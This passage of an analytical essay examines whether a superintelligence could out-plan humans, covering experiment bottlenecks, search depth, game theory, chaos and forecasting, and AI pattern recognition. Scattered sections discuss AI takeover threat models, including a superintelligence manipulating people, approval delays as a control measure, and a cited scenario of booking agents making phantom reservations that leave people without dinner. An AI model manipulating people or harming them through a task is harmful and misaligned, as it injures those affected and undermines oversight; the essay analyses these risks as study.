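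The ceiling comes from the model's assumptions, though, and its value of about ten comes from one of them, the β of 0.1 that Luuk chose to represent an ordinary searcher. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.009, the ceiling against a β of 0.9 would be 100, and when Luuk ran that case, the advantage reached 55 times. With a β of 0.0009, the ceiling was 1,000 and the largest advantage was 82 times. So the model gives no reason to think that ten times human speed is the most a superintelligence could reach in research.

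Luuk also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, and calls this the model's strongest commitment. Each test gives a yes or no about a single hypothesis, and no searcher can run two tests at once or learn anything by reasoning alone. Luuk argues that a new experimental method would itself need testing, and that a perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests, so more informative tests would help little. The second argument holds only if every discovery needs its own test. If one experiment could settle ten hypotheses, a searcher using it would finish well ahead of Luuk's perfect chooser.

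### Whether a better thinker needs fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute these assumptions. They accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they argue that a better thinker can also change which experiments it needs. It may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can also run many poor tests in parallel instead of one good one, or combine tests and do the harder analysis needed to separate the results.

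Testing several things together can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 128 components is faulty. Testing them one at a time will take about 64 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining components together each time will take seven. With a million components, the numbers are about 500,000 and 20. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, but scientists who design them well get some of this benefit.

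Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows that people can greatly speed up a slow step, but the improvement came so late that the whole project was only 13% shorter than planned. A superintelligence might develop the methods sooner, but it would still have to build and test the machines.

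They also argue that thought can replace some experiments altogether, and give Einstein as an example. By their count, general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, the photographs of starlight bending around the sun during the 1919 eclipse. They think the wait delayed nothing important, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. But eight years before the eclipse was 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending, and it was about half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by finishing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. So reasoning fixed the mistake without an experiment, but anyone who had acted on the 1911 figure would have been wrong, despite trusting an exceptional reasoner.

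Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Luuk also doubts that Archimedes could have discovered relativity without the mathematics and observations of the next two thousand years. A superintelligence would start with far more of both, so its wait would depend on which facts were still missing. Old data can be enough to find a universal law like general relativity, but a strategist more often needs particular facts, such as whether a new missile works in the cold.

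Planning without such facts is sometimes good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine could take its ten best guesses and design something that works whichever one is true. They say the builders of the first GPS satellites did this on a small scale by including two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. Generals keep a reserve for the same reason. This approach takes extra resources, however, and works only if one of the guesses is right.

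### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei therefore asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He names five other things that can limit progress: the speed of the outside world, the available data, the predictability of the system, the cooperation of people and institutions, and the laws of physics.

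He expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to loosen with time. A machine might at first have to wait months for experiments on animals, then develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Intelligence would then help little in the first year of a project and much more by the tenth. This suggests that the planning horizon matters a great deal for strategy. A superintelligence with ten years to win could change the factories, weapons and allies available to it, but with only a week it would have to use those that already existed.

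Amodei thinks that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could advance biology by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the field's progress and that researchers could often have made them much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s. It took about 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes, and waiting for experiments doesn't explain the whole delay.

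Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of it in 5 to 10. Both are at least a hundredfold speedup, but the longer period leaves time for successive rounds of experiment. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue hundreds at the same time, but each still needs a few rounds, and a round takes months or years. Luuk's model allows no parallel work, which is one reason its ceilings look so severe. Amodei's figures are guesses, as he says, but they separate two things that a single speedup figure combines: how much a machine can do in a decade, and how soon it can finish any one thing.

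Delays can affect one side in a conflict more than the other. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. A planner that could choose where to compete would prefer contests in which its own moves are quick and its opponent's are slow. Computer networks and financial markets are obvious candidates, and Luuk accepts that the argument from slow experiments is weakest there. Luuk proposes restoring some of the delay by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions. In the digital simulation, such delays made the stronger searcher about five times slower and the weaker one only 1.6 times slower, because the stronger one had been wasting so little time before.

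## What mathematics says about search and adapting opponents

Planning can be slow even when it doesn't involve building anything or waiting for anyone. Chess players see the whole board and know all the rules, but the game has far too many possible continuations for anyone to examine them all. A player has about 35 legal moves on average, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, which makes about 1,225 lines of play after two moves (counting each player's turn as one move). In general, b options per move give bᵈ lines after d moves, so ten moves of chess give about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines. A computer that examined a billion lines a second would need about 32 days to examine them all, and about 107 years to look two moves further.

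### How far ahead extra speed reaches

A machine that becomes S times as fast can examine S times as many lines in the same time. If this lets it look D moves further ahead, then bᴰ = S, and so

D = ln S / ln b

For a millionfold speedup in chess, the added search depth D is 13.8/3.56, or about four moves. If computing power per dollar grows at its long-run rate of about 1.5 times a year, a program that examined every line would gain one move every nine years.

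Good programs skip most of the lines. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is considering a second move. If the first reply examined wins the game for the opponent, the second move is worse, and the other 34 replies don't matter. This method, called alpha–beta pruning, finds a move exactly as good as a full search would. It saves the most work when the search tries the best moves first. In the ideal case, the number of lines falls to about the square root of the original number. The effective branching factor, which is the average number of moves a search must examine at each step ahead, then drops from 35 to 5.9, and a millionfold speedup lets the program search nearly eight moves further ahead.

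| Moves examined at each step | Extra depth at 1,000 times the speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (every legal move in Go) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 35 (every legal move in chess) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5.9 (chess with ideal pruning) | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 (a few plausible moves) | 6.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 |

War can offer far more options per turn than Go. A general with ten units and five possible orders for each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, options per turn. With that many options, a millionfold speedup wouldn't extend an exhaustive search by even one full turn.

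### Better judgement and coarser plans

These figures assume that the machine uses all its extra speed to look further ahead in the same way, which would be wasteful. A chess program searches a limited number of moves ahead, then estimates which side is better placed. If that estimate were perfect, the program would only need to look one move ahead, compare the 35 resulting positions and choose the best. A machine can therefore use its speed to improve the estimate, for example by playing millions of practice games and learning from the results. The formula for D doesn't limit how much it could gain this way. Good judgement also narrows the search. Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer chess, observed that it leaves only a few of the 30 or so legal moves worth considering, as in the last row of the table.

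Planners can also group small decisions into larger ones. A plan with 100 steps and three options at each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions. If the planner can divide it into ten stages of ten steps and work on each stage separately, each stage has only 59,049 versions, or about 590,000 in all. This works if the stages hardly affect one another. An army that burns all its fuel in the first stage has none for the other nine, so the planner has to keep track of whatever the stages share. Finding a good way to divide a problem takes insight, and it can speed up planning far more than a faster processor would.

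Some games with very many possible moves are easy. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel uses nim to refute the usual explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Three heaps of a thousand counters offer 3,000 possible first moves, but a player can win by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), only the last column has an odd number of 1s, so taking one counter from the heap of 7 is a winning move. Fraenkel asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found.

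### What complexity theory proves

Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981) that as the chessboard grows, the time any program needs to play perfectly in the hardest positions grows exponentially. Researchers have proved the same of Go under Japanese rules and of checkers. None of these proofs depends on an unproved assumption.

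These hardness results apply to games generalised to boards of any size, though, and don't establish how hard the game is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the best move in each. Generalised checkers, for example, provably needs exponential time, but in 2007 researchers proved that ordinary checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

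Many other claims about hard planning problems rest on conjectures. The central example is 3-SAT, a problem about yes-or-no decisions that must meet a list of conditions. Each condition specifies outcomes for three decisions and requires at least one of those outcomes. For example, a condition might require that the fleet sails on Monday, the bombers move north, or the ally stays neutral. The task is to find a set of decisions that meets every condition or show that none exists. With n decisions, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Better methods avoid trying most of them, but if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is true, the time needed must still grow exponentially with n in the worst case.

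The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October 2026, and Lance Fortnow discussed OpenAI's that week in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on his blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in a time of about 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), ignoring constants. That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but this is enough to refute the hypothesis. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still half of n when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

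Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method would overtake the best older ones. Even after improvements, the crossover for general 3-SAT is at about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea.

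Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but many of them need only a small change. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which allows the new algorithms but rules out any whose exponent is n to a fixed power below 1, such as n⁰·⁹⁹. For example, in the problem of finding the shortest tour of n towns on a flat map, the hypothesis ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 conjecture still rules out exponents such as n⁰·⁴⁹.

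In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects the result to have no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thinks the result could make computing much more efficient in many areas. Hundreds of studies had relied on this supposed limit, and AI systems showed that it doesn't exist. Other limits that rest only on conjecture deserve some suspicion too. The best-known open question is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem holds whatever the answer is.

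Even a proved limit is little help in predicting who would win a contest, because these results concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and a planner only has to do better than its opponent. A delivery firm whose routes are 2% longer than the shortest possible will beat one whose routes are 10% longer, though neither can find the shortest. If a problem is too hard for anyone to solve exactly, people's solutions are probably some way from the best one, which may leave a machine plenty of room to do better.

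### Why nobody can outwit a coin

In some contests, however, a weaker player can avoid losing to any opponent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p, and the second has worked out p. If p is above one half, the second player should always show tails, which wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1. A first player who shows heads 60% of the time therefore loses an average of a fifth of a penny per round. An observant opponent would need about 100 rounds to be fairly sure of the bias.

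At p = 0.5, the average gain is zero whatever the second player does. People are poor at producing random sequences in their heads, but the first player can toss the penny and show whatever comes up. Even a superintelligence that knew the first player's whole life history could do no better against this, unless it could see the coin or predict how it would land.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side has an equilibrium strategy in every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This strategy guarantees a player the best average result they can secure whatever the opponent does. His minimax theorem states that the best average result the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. An equilibrium strategy often involves choosing at random, but not always with equal probabilities. Suppose a defender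 can guard only one of two bases, and would lose 3 points if the northern base fell and 1 point if the southern one did. If the defender guards the north with probability q, the average loss is 3(1 − q) from an attack there and q from an attack on the south. These are equal when q is three-quarters, so the defender loses 0.75 points on average wherever the attack comes. Choosing by a fair coin toss would be worse, because the attacker could always go north and gain 1.5 points on average.

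The defender had to know the value of each base and do some algebra. In larger games, people usually can't do the equivalent calculation. Chess has an equilibrium strategy too, and a player who followed it would never do worse than the result of perfect play. But nobody knows whether that result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, or which moves secure it. Knowing that a safe strategy exists therefore helps a person little against a strong chess program. Playing random moves wouldn't help either, because they would lose quickly despite being impossible to predict.

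Wars and business rivalries are even further from the theorem's conditions. They often involve more than two sides, with some interests in common, and nobody has a full list of the options. Randomising can still help in small parts of these contests. If a convoy commander tosses a coin to choose between two equally good roads, the enemy can't predict the choice better than chance. But the enemy might mine both roads or attack in a way the commander hadn't considered.

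### A person who can read the machine's plan

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Mehmet Ismail, 2022) argues that people could do more than protect themselves, and that under certain conditions no superhuman AI can exist. Ismail's definition requires a superhuman AI to outperform a rational person in at least one game and never do worse in any. Human experts must also never judge its play to be below average.

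The argument uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. In a version with ten decisions, a player who stops at decision k might get k + 1 points and leave the other k − 1. The player with the last decision does best by stopping. Knowing this, the other player should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. If both players are perfectly rational and expect each other to be rational, the first player would therefore stop at once, getting 2 points and leaving the other 0. In experiments on long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn much more.

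An AI that stopped at once would therefore play worse than the average person. Ismail assumes that a person can read the AI's source code and so knows its strategy, while the AI can't predict the person. If the AI moves first and continues, planning to stop at decision 9, the person stops at decision 8 and gets 9 points to the AI's 7. The person has outperformed the AI, so the AI isn't superhuman by the definition.

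Ismail accepts that the conclusion fails unless the human has access to the AI's strategy, is rational and has a mind that the AI can't model. Access is especially doubtful, because reading the code of a large AI system is very different from knowing what the system will do, and an opponent in a real conflict would be unlikely to publish its plans. The AI, however, could study extensive records of human behaviour. The definition is also too strict to settle who would win a war, since a system that loses one game fails to meet it even if it wins all the others. Even in this game, the AI gets 7 points, far more than the 2 it could have had by stopping at once. The argument does show that secrecy is valuable, because a brilliant planner can lose to a lesser one who has seen its plan.

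### Predictions that change what they predict

An opponent who can't read a plan may still react to its effects. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined case in which three AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. The systems learn to secure seats for their users by making phantom bookings, but their success changes the conditions they learned in, because the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

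Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining. An improvement has a direct benefit, which is what the planner would gain if everyone else behaved as before, and an indirect loss, because others adapt. They prove that the loss outweighs the benefit if the others' adaptations are harmful and strong enough. If an improvement has a direct benefit of 10 and the reactions make the planner lose 12, the planner ends up 2 worse off than if it had changed nothing. If the reactions make it lose only 6, it still gains 4. The proof doesn't establish which case is more common.

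Forecasts can also fail because people react to them. A poll that shows one candidate comfortably ahead may bring out the other side's supporters, which makes the poll wrong. Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very clever forecaster can't fully allow for such reactions, because other people will model the forecaster in turn. The forecaster then needs a model of their model, and so on without end, and wherever it stops, it is again treating its opponents as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range predictions, because traders exploit any pattern until it disappears.

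A published forecast can be correct despite this regress. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if the forecast were 50%, and loses a fifth of a point for every point the forecast rises above that. A forecast of 55% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 54%, but a forecast of 54.2% would come true. The forecaster needs data on how strongly voters react, but it doesn't have to follow an endless chain of reasoning. A planner that keeps its forecast secret causes no reaction until it acts.

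Human opponents also have to stop at some point when reasoning about what the machine expects them to do. If they usually reason two steps ahead, a machine that discovers this can reason three and win. In matching pennies, they could remove this advantage by tossing a coin, but in a more complicated contest people seldom know which options to choose between at random.

Adaptation also takes time, and Trivedi and colleagues note that AI systems can change policy in days, while an organisation might take months. Traders who find a pattern first can profit from it before it vanishes. If rivals took three months to counter each new tactic and a machine needed three days to devise another, every tactic would eventually stop working, but the machine would still be ahead most of the time until it ran out of new tactics.

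## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can predict

Nobody can predict a pinball's path for long, even though it follows simple rules and doesn't react to forecasts as voters and traders do. Heninger (2023) explains why, using a simplified machine without friction in which the ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Two balls that approach a disk along almost the same path hit its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the gap between their paths is at least five times as wide.

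Suppose a player knows the ball's starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

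The ball's motion is chaotic but not random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a chaotic model, a given state always leads to the same future. Laplace's imagined intellect could predict the ball's path forever because it knew every position exactly, but a real forecaster always starts with some error.

### What better measurements buy

If an error starts at size δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, its size after a time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. The time this takes is

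T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a property of the system. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a hundredth of the tolerable error can then predict 13.3 days ahead. Making the measurements ten times more accurate adds (ln 10)/0.35, or 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same 6.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds about 40.

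*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9 and repeat. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, predictions held for 49 steps. With a starting error a million times smaller, they held for only 74 steps.

Once a forecaster knows the rules and can do the calculations, more intelligence can lengthen the forecast horizon T only by reducing the initial error δ. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or infer more from the observations it already has. Heninger and Johnson's essay describes the returns from these improvements as logarithmic.

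### Why perfect data might still not be enough

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the measurements. The formula implies no such limit. Palmer (2024) explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in forecasting a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the eddies within those clouds faster still. These small-scale errors then spread to larger scales. Measuring finer detail therefore makes the initial errors smaller, but they grow more quickly.

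Palmer gives the example of a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes reveals smaller features. If errors in those features grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarter days, and so on. Even after infinitely many halvings, the forecast would reach only

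7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion really behave like this.

The two-week limit on weather forecasting is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations have given limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

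### How much room was left below the limit

Weather forecasters have had daily feedback and powerful computers for decades, yet their hurricane forecasts still had room to improve. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports tests of an AI model on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Its three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

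DeepMind's model has also done well in live use. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) takes these figures from a preliminary analysis of 13 storms. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start. This is weaker evidence than the season's average, because one correct forecast could be luck.

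The AI model gained its extra day mostly by making better use of data that other forecasters also had, and three days is still far short of the two-week limit. Forecasters can therefore have plenty of room to improve even when there is a hard limit on how far ahead anyone can predict.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for the success of such models. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, that predict the weather in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. Small errors grew rapidly in the one-hour version, much as they do in physics-based models. The researchers also trained models on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When predicting the slow variables,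 a model trained on every variable at the finest time step made errors about seven times as large as those of a model trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

They think a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies on large weather patterns without tracking the eddies themselves, so the eddies' fast-growing errors don't spoil the forecast. Ignoring detail may have a drawback, because AI models often do badly on extremes unlike anything in their training data.

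The same paper mentions an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Today's neural networks need about 40 years. The estimate was so high partly because it assumed one method, in which forecasters search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general relationships from the records.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to forecast the weather from 732 starting times in 2020. They then adjusted the starting conditions so that each forecast matched the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. The changes were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, but they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they used 32 days of later weather to make the adjustments.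 Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim don't know how to find such starting conditions in advance. Applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced errors by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from details specific to each case. The adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. They reduced its error at four days by 62%, but the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%.

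GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Vonich and Hakim think the real atmosphere's large patterns may be less sensitive to small errors than Lorenz believed, because their forecasts matched real weather. But they had fitted the forecasts to that same weather, which makes the match weaker evidence. The experiment makes the two-week limit less certain, but it doesn't provide a way to forecast storms a month ahead.

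### Whether brains have a similar limit

*Chaos in Humans* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) argues that chaos also limits how well any intelligence could predict people. In one experiment it cites, researchers flashed a light at the retina. Below nine flashes a second, the nerve cells responded to each flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, it became chaotic. In a group of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure in people, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos at all.

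If the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects behaviour, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, perhaps within a second. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. A superintelligence couldn't simulate a person, try a thousand messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. It would have to rely on general rules about how people behave, as human persuaders do, though its rules might be better.

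Heninger and Johnson think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they describe the main questions about the whole brain as at least partly unsolved. They suggest studying the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, to see how high the limit on manipulation might be, but they hadn't done this when they wrote. They also accept that much behaviour is easy to predict.

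Brains may well be predictable in some respects and chaotic in others. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings taken over 3 to 12 days from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted behaviour, with chaotic bursts when the behaviour changed. Manipulation seldom requires a detailed forecast of anyone's brain, though. A fraudster who phones a parent and pretends to be calling from their child's school can expect the parent to listen, without knowing what the parent will say first. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that a machine could control one person exactly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could learn which approaches usually work.

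### Planning without a detailed forecast

Chaos rules out some plans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This starts a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because a chaotic system somewhere along it would make the next event unpredictable.

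*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning. But it notes that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also use chaos to argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals.

It is also doubtful that a limit on prediction implies a limit on skill. When Heninger's argument appeared on LessWrong as *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader objected that the calculation describes a machine with nobody playing it. It therefore can't show how well anyone could play. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them. They do well by keeping the ball away from the places where its motion is chaotic. *Chaos alone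 is no bar to superintelligence* makes the broader claim that chaos limits what such a system could do but wouldn't stop it outsmarting humanity.

A planner can often work with probabilities when it can't predict individual events. If a message persuades 3% of readers, it will probably persuade between 265 and 335 people out of 10,000, even if nobody can say which ones. This works only if people decide independently, without copying one another, and the 3% rate stays the same. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

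Weather forecasters estimate probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. DeepMind now produces 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. Palmer describes how relief agencies send food and medicine before a disaster once its forecast probability passes a preset threshold. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm in a strike, the agency should send them whenever the chance of a strike is above 20%.

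Correcting course can achieve much more than a long forecast. If a pinball player could reposition the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, and the player could keep this up indefinitely. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed adjustments can make a chaotic system follow a regular, repeating path, even when nobody knows the system's equations.

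To control a chaotic system in this way, a planner must be able to influence whatever the uncertainty affects, and do so before the errors grow too large. A general who receives reports every morning and can move troops by the evening may be able to correct a campaign that nobody could have planned in full. Controlling a brain completely would require precise microscopic changes inside it more than once a second. Fast thinking is especially valuable for making corrections, but only if information and orders also travel quickly.

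A planner can also delay decisions until the forecast improves. If evacuating a city takes two days, officials don't need to decide a week before the storm. Waiting works when it does little harm and the important information will arrive before the deadline. It is less useful for slow projects. A navy that needs ten years to build an aircraft carrier has to start before it can know which war the ship will fight in.

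Finally, a planner may be able to make the system more predictable. Traffic engineers design roads to avoid chaotic flow, and computer circuits hold each bit at 0 or 1 so that tiny disturbances don't build up. An army that blocks every mountain pass but one can more easily predict where the enemy will cross. The planner needs enough control over its surroundings to do this, and an opponent may try to undo it. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring chaos back into the game. People facing a better planner might also try to make events less predictable, but they would have to deal with the same unpredictability.

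## Pattern recognition and the limits of data

The physical laws that govern a pinball are known, but anyone predicting voters, soldiers or markets has to infer patterns from records of past behavior. Machines already find some kinds of patterns better than people do, including patterns in images that specialists had studied for decades. But the records don't contain the answer to every question, however well anyone searches them.

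### Patterns that specialists had missed

Doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without noticing that it reveals a patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to tell photographs of men's retinas from women's. Given one of each, the network would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time (a measure called the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing.

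*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar network that clinicians later built without writing any code. They trained it on 173,819 photographs, and on later photographs from the same project it was right 86.5% of the time. Always answering "woman" would have been right 56% of the time. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. In that group, it did nearly as well as it had on the project's photographs when the patient's central retina was healthy, but much worse when it was not.

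Retina specialists can't readily do this task, and learning that it is possible hasn't taught them how. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the predictions as still elusive. The photographs had contained the information all along, so the specialists' failure didn't show how much improvement on their performance was possible.

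Something similar happened with the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Medical schools taught that an ECG couldn't reveal structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve, which doctors diagnose with ultrasound. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* (2026) describes EchoNext, a program trained on more than 1.2 million ECGs paired with ultrasound results. In a test on 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext was 77% accurate, compared with 64% for 13 cardiologists. When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's score, their accuracy rose only to 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* (2025).

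A cardiologist who read 50 ECGs every working day would need about a century to read 1.2 million, and would seldom learn the ultrasound results. EchoNext's training provided far more examples and far better feedback than any doctor gets. A military strategist can't get comparable practice, because far too few wars have been recorded.

Patterns can also weaken when conditions change. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a smaller public version of EchoNext on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Its AUC was 79%, compared with 82% on data from the New York hospital where its developers had trained it. It also greatly overestimated the risk of particular heart conditions, giving patients an average 40% chance of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, when only 5% had it. The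 model had the same fault in New York, and a simple correction removed most of it. But anyone who had taken the uncorrected scores as probabilities would have made bad decisions, even though the model ranks patients well.

### Protein shapes

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years, a competition called CASP tests prediction programs on shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold placed the backbone of a typical protein to within 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

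AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. Other teams also used this kind of evidence and could learn from the same public archive of about 100,000 known structures, so AlphaFold's lead came largely from a better method. But its accuracy drops substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 related proteins.

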